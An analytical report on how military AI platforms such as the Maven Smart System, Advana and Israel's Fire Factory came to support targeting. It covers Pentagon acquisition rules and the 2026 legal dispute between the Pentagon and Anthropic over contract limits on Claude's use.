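On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. His four-page memo contained almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The geospatial agency had to hand administration and oversight of the platform to the AI office, and all Maven contracts had to move to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. The office of the undersecretary for research and engineering could change the timetable if a step threatened to interrupt service to the troops.

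Feinberg expected the new status to bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. By then, every combatant command was using the platform, according to Manson (2026) in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*. Maven seems to have spread first and acquired much of its formal structure afterwards. Emelia Probasco, a co-author of *Beyond Targeting*, told DefenseScoop that Maven had succeeded because it had very little structure, and that it would probably not have grown so fast if it had become a program of record earlier. Probasco also blamed the lack of that status for the absence of formal training.

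The order to make Maven a program of record is well documented, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Prior (2026) wrote in *Palantir Technologies*, a short stock-market article of October 8, that the department had designated Maven a program of record, but cited no document or date and may have meant the March memo. On November 24, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still referred to a directive to develop the platform into a program of record.

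The accountability that Feinberg promised is also hard to see from outside. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) named Army Colonel Molly Solsbury as director in August. In November an anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury no longer held the post, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who did. By then the AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, which still supports the platform, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's redesigned website lists only its two most senior officials.

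### How a strike passes through the platform

The Maven Smart System can combine drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and information about their supplies. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected its version to 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

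Recognition models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can check the label, then turn the box into a "detection" and send it into a targeting workflow with a few clicks. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, demonstrated this publicly in March 2026.

Next, the platform proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike. The user can compare how soon each could attack, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. The user chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen, then watches the effects through surveillance feeds. The user can therefore identify a target, order an attack on it and assess the result on one platform.

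Staff used to do this work with eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. Cukor has said that people once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that is roughly right, the platform could make targeting much faster, mostly by reducing copying and searching, without shortening anyone's deliberation. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is possible, but CSIS does not compare mistakes before and after the platform was introduced.

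Pentagon officials present Maven as a tool for people, who make the decisions throughout. In Stanley's demonstration, a person picks the detection, chooses among the proposed options and sends the strike forward. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) quotes Stanley describing the purpose as "making better decisions faster". A former senior defense official criticized the demonstration, likening it to a long Palantir commercial, but agreed that people make the decisions. The official told DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

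In Manson's interviews, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is evidence of fast approval, but the officer may have accepted the detections because they were correct. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it began helping Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system and predicted that "all this stuff will become automated".

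The former official also told DefenseScoop that staff can use the platform in two ways. They can use it to come up with targets for people to review, or they can do the targeting from the platform itself. The official said program-of-record status could, in theory, encourage the second use, and called that "a big deal".

### What the numbers show

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The assessment says many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

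The corps achieved the hundredfold reduction in staff in an exercise, whereas the Iraq cell worked in a real war. The quoted passage also leaves open whether the 20 people depended on analysts and engineers elsewhere, and it doesn't compare how many targets each cell got wrong. Some large saving is still plausible, given how much time people once spent moving data by hand.

The number of users has grown just as quickly. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, put the number at more than 100,000 by September 2026. Mazol linked the latest increase to the Iran war, but much of it might have happened anyway, since the number of users had already multiplied by about two and a half in the eight months before January and roughly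 doubled in the eight months after. The number of users is also little guide to how people use Maven, because the same platform serves people who plan strikes and people who track supplies.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and, according to media reports, hit a school. CSIS describes that number of targets as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but doesn't name the earlier operation used for comparison. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. In September Stanley told a conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

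That works out at about 342 targets a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. It is tempting to conclude that someone had four minutes to think about each target, but the rate doesn't show how long any decision took. Many teams can work at once, and they can start days or months before the attack. The relation is simple:

targets under consideration at once = targets struck per day × average days spent on each

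A force could carry out 342 strikes a day whether each target took ten minutes or two days from nomination to strike. At ten minutes, two or three targets would be under consideration at any moment, and at two days there would be 684. Giving each target one hour of an analyst's attention would take 342 hours a day, or 43 people on eight-hour shifts. A force with 100,000 Maven accounts could easily supply them, but finding out whether it did would require logs that show when each person opened a file and when they approved it.

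The total also can't show how much of the pace was due to Maven, because the number of aircraft, the stock of munitions and the strength of Iran's air defenses all affect how many targets a force can strike. Stanley's remark that Maven helped is credible, since the military used the platform widely in the war, but it doesn't distinguish targets the software found from targets planners had listed years before and merely managed on the platform. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to AFP on how Maven had performed.

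### Did the founders aim at targeting?

Maven's history could be told as a gradual drift from helping analysts watch video to helping choose what to bomb. In the March demonstration, Stanley, who once led the project, explained that people who watch screens for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things, and that the first goal was to direct their attention.

Manson's reporting makes the founders' aims look more warlike. According to Kraus, Cukor's interest in military software began in Afghanistan soon after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when American forces kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between them in PowerPoint. The team called its work algorithmic warfare and took its first product to special operations troops. When a job applicant said they wanted to "reduce the non-American population", the early team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered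 them the job. Another team member spoke enthusiastically about AI as a way to kill people.

These are a few remarks from a large group, and other members had different hopes. Cukor gave some suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women abducted by the Islamic State. He believed that better intelligence might have made an American rescue possible. One important team member had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 and argued that an algorithm would never have taken the shot. Both hopes concerned military operations, but neither was a plan to build a system that nominates targets and assigns weapons to them.

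The evidence that the change was deliberate is stronger for the later steps. The 18th Airborne Corps set out to test targeting in 2020. In 2022 it chose to send potential targets to Ukraine and thought carefully about what to call them. Koops considers it essential to function creep that the change goes unnoticed, but this was obviously different from labelling video. The early team probably expected its software to help soldiers find people to attack or capture, but the platform that resulted, which ranks weapons and has 100,000 users, developed through experiments that nobody had planned in 2017.

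It is harder to establish whether someone approved each new purpose. Maven's goal of integrating big data and machine learning was broad enough to cover almost anything, including targeting, so the project never clearly exceeded it. The tests in 2020 and the support to Ukraine may also have had classified approvals. The public can see a broad mandate from 2017 and a detailed order from 2026, but most of Maven's growth happened between the two.

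Maven is therefore an imperfect example of back-office software that was later used in combat. It began close to operations, as a tool for sorting intelligence, and has recently spread from strikes to office work such as logistics and budgeting. Google's employees probably had the best grounds for calling it function creep. Their managers had promised that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, but the promise did not rule out using it to find targets.

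## Why do purchasing rules let a tool's purpose change?

When the US military buys a missile, officials must state its purpose several times before anyone can fire it. For a software platform, officials may have to state the purpose only once, in general terms, and thousands of people can then find new uses for it. Maven grew with unusually little structure, but the ordinary rules for buying software now allow much of the same freedom.

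### Buying a missile

Large hardware programs follow the steps in the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020). Suppose the Navy wants a missile that can sink ships. Officials first have to describe the threat and explain why existing weapons can't deal with it. They then need approval at each of three milestones, first to mature the technology, then to engineer the missile, and finally to start production. Before the second milestone, the military approves detailed requirements, such as the missile's range and the kinds of ship it must sink. Testers later check the missile against those requirements, and lawyers review whether it is lawful. In 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of the office that oversees this testing and began replacing its system for approving requirements.

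If the Navy later wants an anti-ship missile to hit trucks on land, the missile will probably need a new seeker, which means new requirements, new money and new tests. The hardware already prevents very different uses, so the rules don't have to.

### Buying a platform

The Pentagon's software purchases often begin with a prototype agreement, commonly a kind of contract called an Other Transaction, which is exempt from most procurement regulations. If companies competed for the prototype and the winner completed it successfully, the Pentagon can order production from that company without another competition. Officials have to decide whether the prototype worked, but they don't have to reconsider what else the finished product might do.

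The program can then use the software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon created in 2020 for software that suppliers release in small steps. The pathway starts with a short statement of what users need. At least once a year, the users and their sponsors assess whether the software has been worth the money. A platform that has gained a valuable new purpose would do well in that assessment.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, made this pathway the preferred route for all Pentagon software programs. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The instruction exempts software still in research or early prototyping, but its rules apply once the software enters operational use.

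Offices must also buy through department-wide agreements unless the mission or the cost calls for something else. One such agreement, which the Army signed with Palantir in 2025, replaced 75 separate contracts. This can save money and a lot of paperwork. But each separate contract was also an occasion to write down what the software was for, and a unit that gets accounts under an existing license may never have to do that.

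The software keeps changing after delivery. Under the instruction, teams should treat software as "never done" and test it continuously instead of only at a final gate. This makes sense because if a model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, its users need a correction within days, and an approval process designed for missiles could take years. But a team could also use continuous updates to add target ranking to a labelling tool in a routine release.

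Security approvals can move with the software too. Before a program runs on a military network, an official has to accept the risk that it will leak data or let an attacker in. The instruction directs these officials to accept standard evidence from elsewhere in the department, such as lists of components and security scans, to avoid repeating work. That is sensible, since a flaw in the code is present wherever the program is used. But the evidence mostly concerns whether someone could attack the program, not whether it is accurate enough for a particular use, and a supply office and a targeting cell may need very different levels of accuracy.

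Users can also add functions themselves. According to Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS, Maven Logic lets users build and release functions powered by language models without writing code, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organization's own information and tools. Building such tools is becoming an ordinary skill. In July 2026, the Pentagon's AI office was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

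Suppose a supply officer builds a function that reads status reports and lists the friendly trucks most likely to break down. A colleague in the targeting cell copies it, gives it reports on enemy trucks and asks which ones to strike first. A maintenance tool now helps choose targets, even though the military has bought nothing new and the vendor hasn't changed its software.

The table simplifies both routes to show where someone must restate the purpose.

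| Event | Missile | Software platform |
|---|---|---|
| The military identifies a need | Yes, for a particular threat | Yes, but the statement can be broad |
| A prototype succeeds | Yes, in detailed requirements | Not necessarily |
| The product is ready for use | Yes, in tests and a legal review | Partly, in benchmarks for AI functions |
| Another unit wants it | Rarely, but its use stays much the same | Rarely, and its use may differ |
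| The supplier changes it | Yes, if the change is major | Only if someone treats the change as a new capability |
| A user builds a new function | Does not arise | Only if someone treats the function as a new capability |

### The check that remains

The software rules do contain one strong check. For each "AI-enabled capability", the instruction requires offices to determine the risks of the particular use, set measurable benchmarks, verify before deployment that the software meets them, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The instruction also covers software made with no-code tools and still requires operational testing. Harper (2026) points out in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that it also makes developers responsible for code that AI wrote for them.

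This check can miss a change of purpose, depending on what people count as a new capability. If the targeting cell's copy of the truck function counts as one, someone has to set a benchmark suited to choosing targets, but if it counts as another use of Maven Logic, it may only ever have to meet a benchmark for predicting breakdowns. The officer who copied the function is probably the first person who could ask whether it is a new capability, but that officer also wants to use it that afternoon.

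Political pressure makes a pause less likely. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Such an order doesn't necessarily remove any checks, but officials who have to show progress on adoption have little reason to ask whether a popular tool is being used for a new purpose.

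A departure from a plan is also hard to notice if the plan was never specific. The Maven Smart System now belongs to a larger effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the US services and their allies. The Pentagon describes it as a series of connected capabilities, with no single system at its center. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding the effort and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress toward them. According to CSIS, the auditors also found duplicated work, limited awareness of lessons from experiments and overly restrictive rules on data.

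The auditors were worried about waste and delay, and their findings don't show that any tool came to be used for targeting. Fixing some of the problems they raised could even make that change easier. Restrictive data rules slow down a joint command system, but they can also keep a maintenance database out of a targeting program. An office that removes such a rule for good reasons may also remove the only requirement to ask permission before using the data in a new way.

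### Limits in the contract

A supplier can write limits on use into its contract, which lets a private company restrict what an army may do. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a company should have that power.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The military's terms allowed uses forbidden to Anthropic's ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not directly see how the military used the model.

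In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI assistants. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either name it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

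Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the military and some others six months to transition. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time when it wanted an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander can't wait for a company's lawyers during an attack. Michael also warned that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during an operation,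 and said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier's power to withhold or set conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

Anthropic based its argument mainly on its model's capabilities. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company denied wanting a say over operations. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about, and he repeatedly offered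 to help the military move to another supplier.

Once Anthropic has handed over a model, it can't access, change or switch off the copy on military systems, so there was little basis for the fear of a remote shutdown. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models of its kind. The concern about later versions is harder to dismiss, because the military needs new models to keep up and Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. But cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new version before they approve it, and the government did not explain in its records why those tests would miss a problem.

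Both sides accepted that Claude could help people decide whom to strike. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have stopped Claude from ranking targets for an officer who approved each one in seconds. Anthropic's terms could therefore have kept Claude out of an autonomous weapon but would have done little to limit how it shaped people's decisions to use force.

A contract that permits "any lawful use" is even broader than one for "data integration", and under it no lawful use could count as function creep. Outsiders and later officials therefore can't learn from the contract what the tool was supposed to do. The military can still set limits through its own policies, and a use the contract permits may still be unwise or poorly tested.

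### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and a different court heard the case on each. On August 27, 2026, the federal district court in Northern California ruled for the company on the first, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The judge found that Anthropic was not such an adversary, and doubted the threat mainly because of the government's own conduct. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and on March 4, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose a different supplier.

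The second law is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that good intentions were no defense. It accepted that Anthropic shaped each new version of Claude through training, and reasoned that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

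Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. That would weaken contract terms as a check far beyond this dispute, because a supplier that insisted on limits could lose much more than the contract under negotiation.

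On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The second designation remains in effect for now.

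### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched "months ago". In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had already been replaced with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells the platform, so it had an interest in saying this. But the withdrawal took longer than the Pentagon had planned because so many systems contained Claude, according to a BBC report summarized in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

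Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but neither remark concerns accuracy. Two models can give different answers to the same question about an enemy's intentions, so changing the model may change what officers decide even though the platform looks the same. The switch came before the September instruction took effect, so its rule on benchmarks did not apply, although the Pentagon may have run similar tests under older rules.

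Other suppliers had already relaxed their limits. In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In February 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to work on weapons. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had all agreed to provide their models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

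OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, a competitor, dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, because a company's published usage policy may differ from the terms it signs with a military. Even a strict policy lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

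### NATO, Britain and China

Some buyers have stated a targeting purpose from the start. NATO listed targeting, intelligence and planning among the intended uses of Maven, and completed the purchase in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. In September 2025, the British government announced a partnership with Palantir that could involve up to £750 million of defense work over five years. It said they would develop AI to speed up decisions, planning and targeting. If these tools later help select targets, that use will have been planned. NATO's quick purchase suggests that a buyer can name a sensitive purpose without much delay.

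Chinese purchasing records give a rough idea of how much military AI is for support work. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 AI contracts the Chinese military made public in 2020. Roughly a tenth were for predictive maintenance and logistics, nearly a fifth were for intelligence and surveillance, and about a third were for intelligent and autonomous vehicles. Support work therefore made up roughly 10 to 30 percent, depending on how much of the intelligence category counts as sorting and analysis. The sample leaves out classified purchases and is now six years old. It also records what Chinese units asked for, so it can't show whether a maintenance tool was later used for something else.

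## Have logistics and maintenance tools come to influence the use of force?

A maintenance tool can affect the use of force while doing exactly the job its buyers approved. Suppose an air base has 20 strike aircraft and its staff are planning a month of attacks. A maintenance program forecasts part failures on eight aircraft, so mechanics ground them. The other 12 can each fly two missions a day and attack one target per mission, which allows 24 attacks. The base also has 600 guided bombs and uses one per target. The supply program spreads the bombs evenly over 30 days, which allows 20 attacks a day. Planners have to work within the lower figure:

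attacks proposed per day ≤ the smaller of (available aircraft × missions per day) and (bombs in stock ÷ days they must last)

The commander sees 20 proposed attacks. The target ranked 21st has to wait, although nobody recommended sparing it.

A logistics tool influences the number of attacks only when it sets the tightest limit. In this example, the maintenance forecast makes no difference, because even if mechanics cleared all eight grounded aircraft, planners would still be short of bombs and would still propose 20 attacks. The supply program does make a difference, and its limit depends heavily on how long it assumes the war will last. If the bombs had to last 90 days, the limit would fall to fewer than seven attacks a day. If they had to last only 15, there would be enough for 40 a day, and the aircraft would become the limit.

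Supply software can also influence how force is used. If it reserves small guided bombs, planners may propose a larger bomb, which could harm more people nearby, or they may abandon the target. A commander can overrule the software by calling the depot or using up the reserve. Armies also worked within such limits long before software calculated them.

Officials credit preparation and supply with setting the pace of attacks. In March 2026 Israel's military reported that it had carried out 7,600 strikes in Iran. Amir Baram, the director general of Israel's defense ministry, said that months of preparation had let the military operate "with virtually no constraints" there and in Lebanon (Breaking Defense, 2026). His remark supports the claim that supply can limit attacks, but it doesn't show that AI helped lift that limit.

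### How strong is the evidence?

The cases below fall into three grades. Influence is documented if people in a position to know have described how the tool or rule changed what forces attacked. It is plausible if the tool has a known role close to such decisions but an unknown effect on them. The grade is "no evidence" if no public source connects the tool to a decision about force, though relevant records may be secret.

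| Case | Original purpose | Later use | Role of AI | Influence on force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force predictive maintenance | Forecasting part failures | The same | Central | No evidence |
| Army Vantage | Readiness data | Wider data analysis | Partial | No evidence |
| Advana | Financial audit | Munitions deliveries, war planning | Small at first, growing | Plausible |
| Maven at US Transportation Command | Sorting drone video | Awareness of transport operations | Unclear | No evidence |
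| Maven's supply and readiness data | Sorting drone video | Planning around munitions stocks | Partial | Plausible |
| Fire Factory | Organizing air raids | The same | Reported, but method unknown | Plausible |
| Ukraine's points scheme | Rewarding drone units | More targets and more kinds of mission | Almost none in the rule itself | Documented |

### Maintenance forecasts and readiness data

Predictive maintenance software, such as the Air Force's PANDA program, uses sensor readings, repair records and other data to forecast which parts will fail, so that mechanics can replace them in time. Such tools could matter a great deal, because many American combat aircraft are out of action at any given time. *Toward an AI-Powered Logistics Grid for Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul* (Gebhardt, 2026) cites government audits which found that no tactical aircraft variant they reviewed met its availability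 goal in fiscal year 2023. The F-35 fighter was available about 55 percent of the time, against an objective of 90 percent.

Better forecasts alone would not close the gap. Gebhardt, who works for the software company Govini and wants much more AI in maintenance, mainly blames the government's lack of access to technical data. Mechanics are often not allowed to make a replacement part or do a repair without designs that belong to the manufacturer. The Navy could not repair one generator component of its F/A-18 jets because the contractor would not share the data, and an accurate warning that the component was about to fail would not have changed that.

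Mechanics also work around bad software. The F-35's logistics system, ALIS, was so frustrating that mechanics manually did tasks it should have automated, and the Pentagon had to pay for a complete redesign. This is some evidence that maintenance staff do not simply accept what is on the screen.

A maintenance model can ground a sound aircraft with a false warning or let a faulty one fly a mission by missing the fault. Wood and colleagues point out that these models are trained mostly on data from aircraft that came back, so they may be worst at predicting the gravest failures. These errors could change which attacks are possible, but there appears to be no public example of a forecast that did so.

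Army Vantage, a data platform that Palantir built for the US Army, began as a way for leaders to see readiness data from many separate databases in one place, such as whether a unit had enough trained soldiers and working vehicles. The Army collects readiness data partly to decide which units it can send to fight, so this information has always had some bearing on the use of force. That doesn't show that Vantage changed any such decision. Palantir also supplies the Maven Smart System, but a shared supplier is not evidence that data passed between the two platforms.

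### Advana

Advana, short for "Advancing Analytics", has moved further from its original purpose than any other American tool discussed here. It began during Donald Trump's first term as part of the Pentagon's effort to pass a financial audit. According to ExecutiveGov's *DoD Uses Single Platform to Analyze Audit, Business Data*, David Norquist, then deputy defense secretary, told senators that Advana automated the quarterly review of spending commitments and had helped analysts find $316 million in high-risk funds. It had about 7,000 users at the time.

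Advana's operational role grew quickly. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) dates its launch to 2021, probably referring to its introduction across the department. Less than a year later, it was helping American troops and their European partners track and deliver munitions to Ukraine. By 2023 it had more than 72,000 users. Units tried it out in major wargames, and it became the main data platform for operational logistics and for the Joint Staff's planning for large wars.

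The Pentagon was open about this change. O'Toole's *Advana Enterprise Platform Capabilities*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's AI office, describes an early focus on the "back office", followed by a stage called "Expand to Operational Mission Support", with the pandemic, the evacuation from Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine as examples. According to the Department of Defense's *Advana Industry Day*, the department also placed data teams inside the combatant commands and extended Advana to JWICS, a top-secret network. The expansion looks planned, at least from the second stage on, though the slides don't show who approved it or when.

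The word "Ukraine" on such a slide could also refer to either accounting or tracking deliveries. The DoD Inspector General's *Transparency of the DoD's Reporting of Additional Ukraine Supplemental Appropriations Act* (2022) describes how the Pentagon used Advana to report its spending of $20.1 billion in extra funds, which is ordinary accounting. Tracking deliveries of shells is closer to the fighting, because gun crews can only fire the shells that reach them. But a tool can track a delivery without influencing the decision to send it, and Ukrainian commanders still chose the targets.

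These tools are more likely to influence the use of force through war planning. In 2024, officials decided to divide Advana into one part for combat forces' urgent and often classified needs and another for business records. The parts would stay connected so that commanders could use supply and contract data in their plans. Staff cuts then delayed the work. In January 2026, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* ordered a different division, with one team for financial management and another for a new War Data Platform, which would supply data to AI agents and other applications. A third team would move Advana's remaining applications to the new platform.

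The memo gave officials 120 days to formally document the War Data Platform's requirements. Advana had by then served for years in the roles Defense One describes, so the formal requirements came after the software was in use, much as they did with Maven. For most of that time, Advana was used mainly to collect and analyze data, and AI played a smaller part than the Pentagon now intends.

Joint Staff planners relied on Advana when they worked out how to fight a large war, so its influence on the use of force is plausible. However, no public account identifies a plan that would have been different without it.

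### Maven moves into logistics

Data has also moved in the opposite direction, from support work into a platform known for targeting. In 2025, US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies around the world, began using the Maven Smart System to improve its awareness of operations in the areas it serves. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reports that its commander, General Randall Reed, and its operations staff pushed for the change. Transport can determine whether a force can attack, but the article does not connect the command's use of Maven to a particular attack.

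Defense One reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September 2026 that the department wanted Maven to take in data on readiness, force locations, supply chains and budgets, and to add modeling and simulation. The Iran war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions stocks.

Later that month, Stanley asked whether the Pentagon had built the supply chains to sustain a campaign like the one against Iran for months or years, and called this "a challenge". Harper reported that Stanley considered the department very good at using data tactically but not at connecting logistics all the way back to procurement. The Pentagon was working on that connection to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days.

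These remarks suggest that Maven's supply data had little influence on the Iran campaign. The platform already held some supply information, but Stanley probably would not have described the rest as unfinished work if that data had been setting the daily limit on attacks.

That could change once the work is finished. To plan with a 90-day picture, someone has to decide how much to hold back for the third month. At the air base, lengthening the period from 30 to 90 days cut the limit from 20 attacks a day to fewer than seven. The platform may improve officers' planning if they can see that assumption and argue about it, but if it is a default setting that few people know about, it could determine how many attacks they propose.

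### The case for better supply data

Every commander plans around some estimate of supplies, and without a good database that estimate may come from an old spreadsheet. Officials told Defense One that without upgrades to Advana, simple requests would again require phone calls and emails and take days or weeks. A commander with accurate figures can cancel an offensive that would run out of shells in its third week. Planners who know the right small bomb is in stock have no reason to use a larger one. A former senior defense official considered such data essential to "getting ahead" of an enemy's attempts to cut off supplies.

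This is a strong argument, since bad data doesn't obviously help anyone under attack. The evidence for it comes mainly from officials who ran or used these systems and from wargames whose results they described in general terms. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of commanders' decisions with and without the tools. Better supply can also increase the use of force, because if munitions no longer limit a campaign, a commander may attack lawful targets that the army would previously have left alone. Shereshevsky fears that AI will encourage such attacks.

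The benefit also depends on whether the figures are right. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository*, published in May 2026, examined the data that enters Advana, which collects from 437 systems. MeriTalk reports that the AI office had failed to put in place several required interface controls, which are meant to keep data complete and accurate as it moves between systems. Without them, an error such as a delivery that never reached the database is harder to catch, though their absence doesn't prove that any figure was wrong.

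Outsiders have also lost one source of information about Advana's performance. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's financial report for fiscal year 2025 was the first to omit Advana since the platform began. The department said it was trying to be more concise.

### Israel's Fire Factory

Fire Factory, an Israeli military program, combines supply calculations with strike planning. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) reported that the military used one AI system to recommend targets for air strikes and could then use Fire Factory to assemble the raids quickly. Fire Factory uses data about targets the military has already approved to calculate munition loads, rank the targets, assign thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. People vet and approve the individual targets and the raid plans.

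As described, the program can't add targets to the approved list, but it can influence which are attacked first. Suppose the list contains 300 targets and the air force can attack 60 tonight. Unless someone changes the proposed order, it determines which 240 wait, and some of those may move or stop mattering before they are attacked. The schedule could also affect how many civilians die, because an office may be full during the day and empty at night.

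Fire Factory's logistics function seems to have been part of strike planning from the start, which makes it a poor example of a support tool that gradually came to be used for combat. When the report on it appeared in July 2023, before the war in Gaza, the program was already assigning targets to aircraft.

It is also unclear how much of Fire Factory is AI. Bloomberg called it an AI model, but assigning aircraft to targets and drawing up a timetable are standard optimization problems that ordinary software can solve without learning from data. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an analysis from a British defense think tank, urges similar caution about Israel's other targeting software, noting that militaries have used computers to process intelligence for decades.

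The military would not comment on specific operations, so outsiders don't know how often officers changed Fire Factory's plans. This may also vary, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that Israeli targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. It is plausible that Fire Factory has influenced the use of force, and the case is stronger than for Advana because Fire Factory produces plans of attack. Documenting that influence would require records of what the program proposed and what officers then ordered.

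### Ukraine's points for hits

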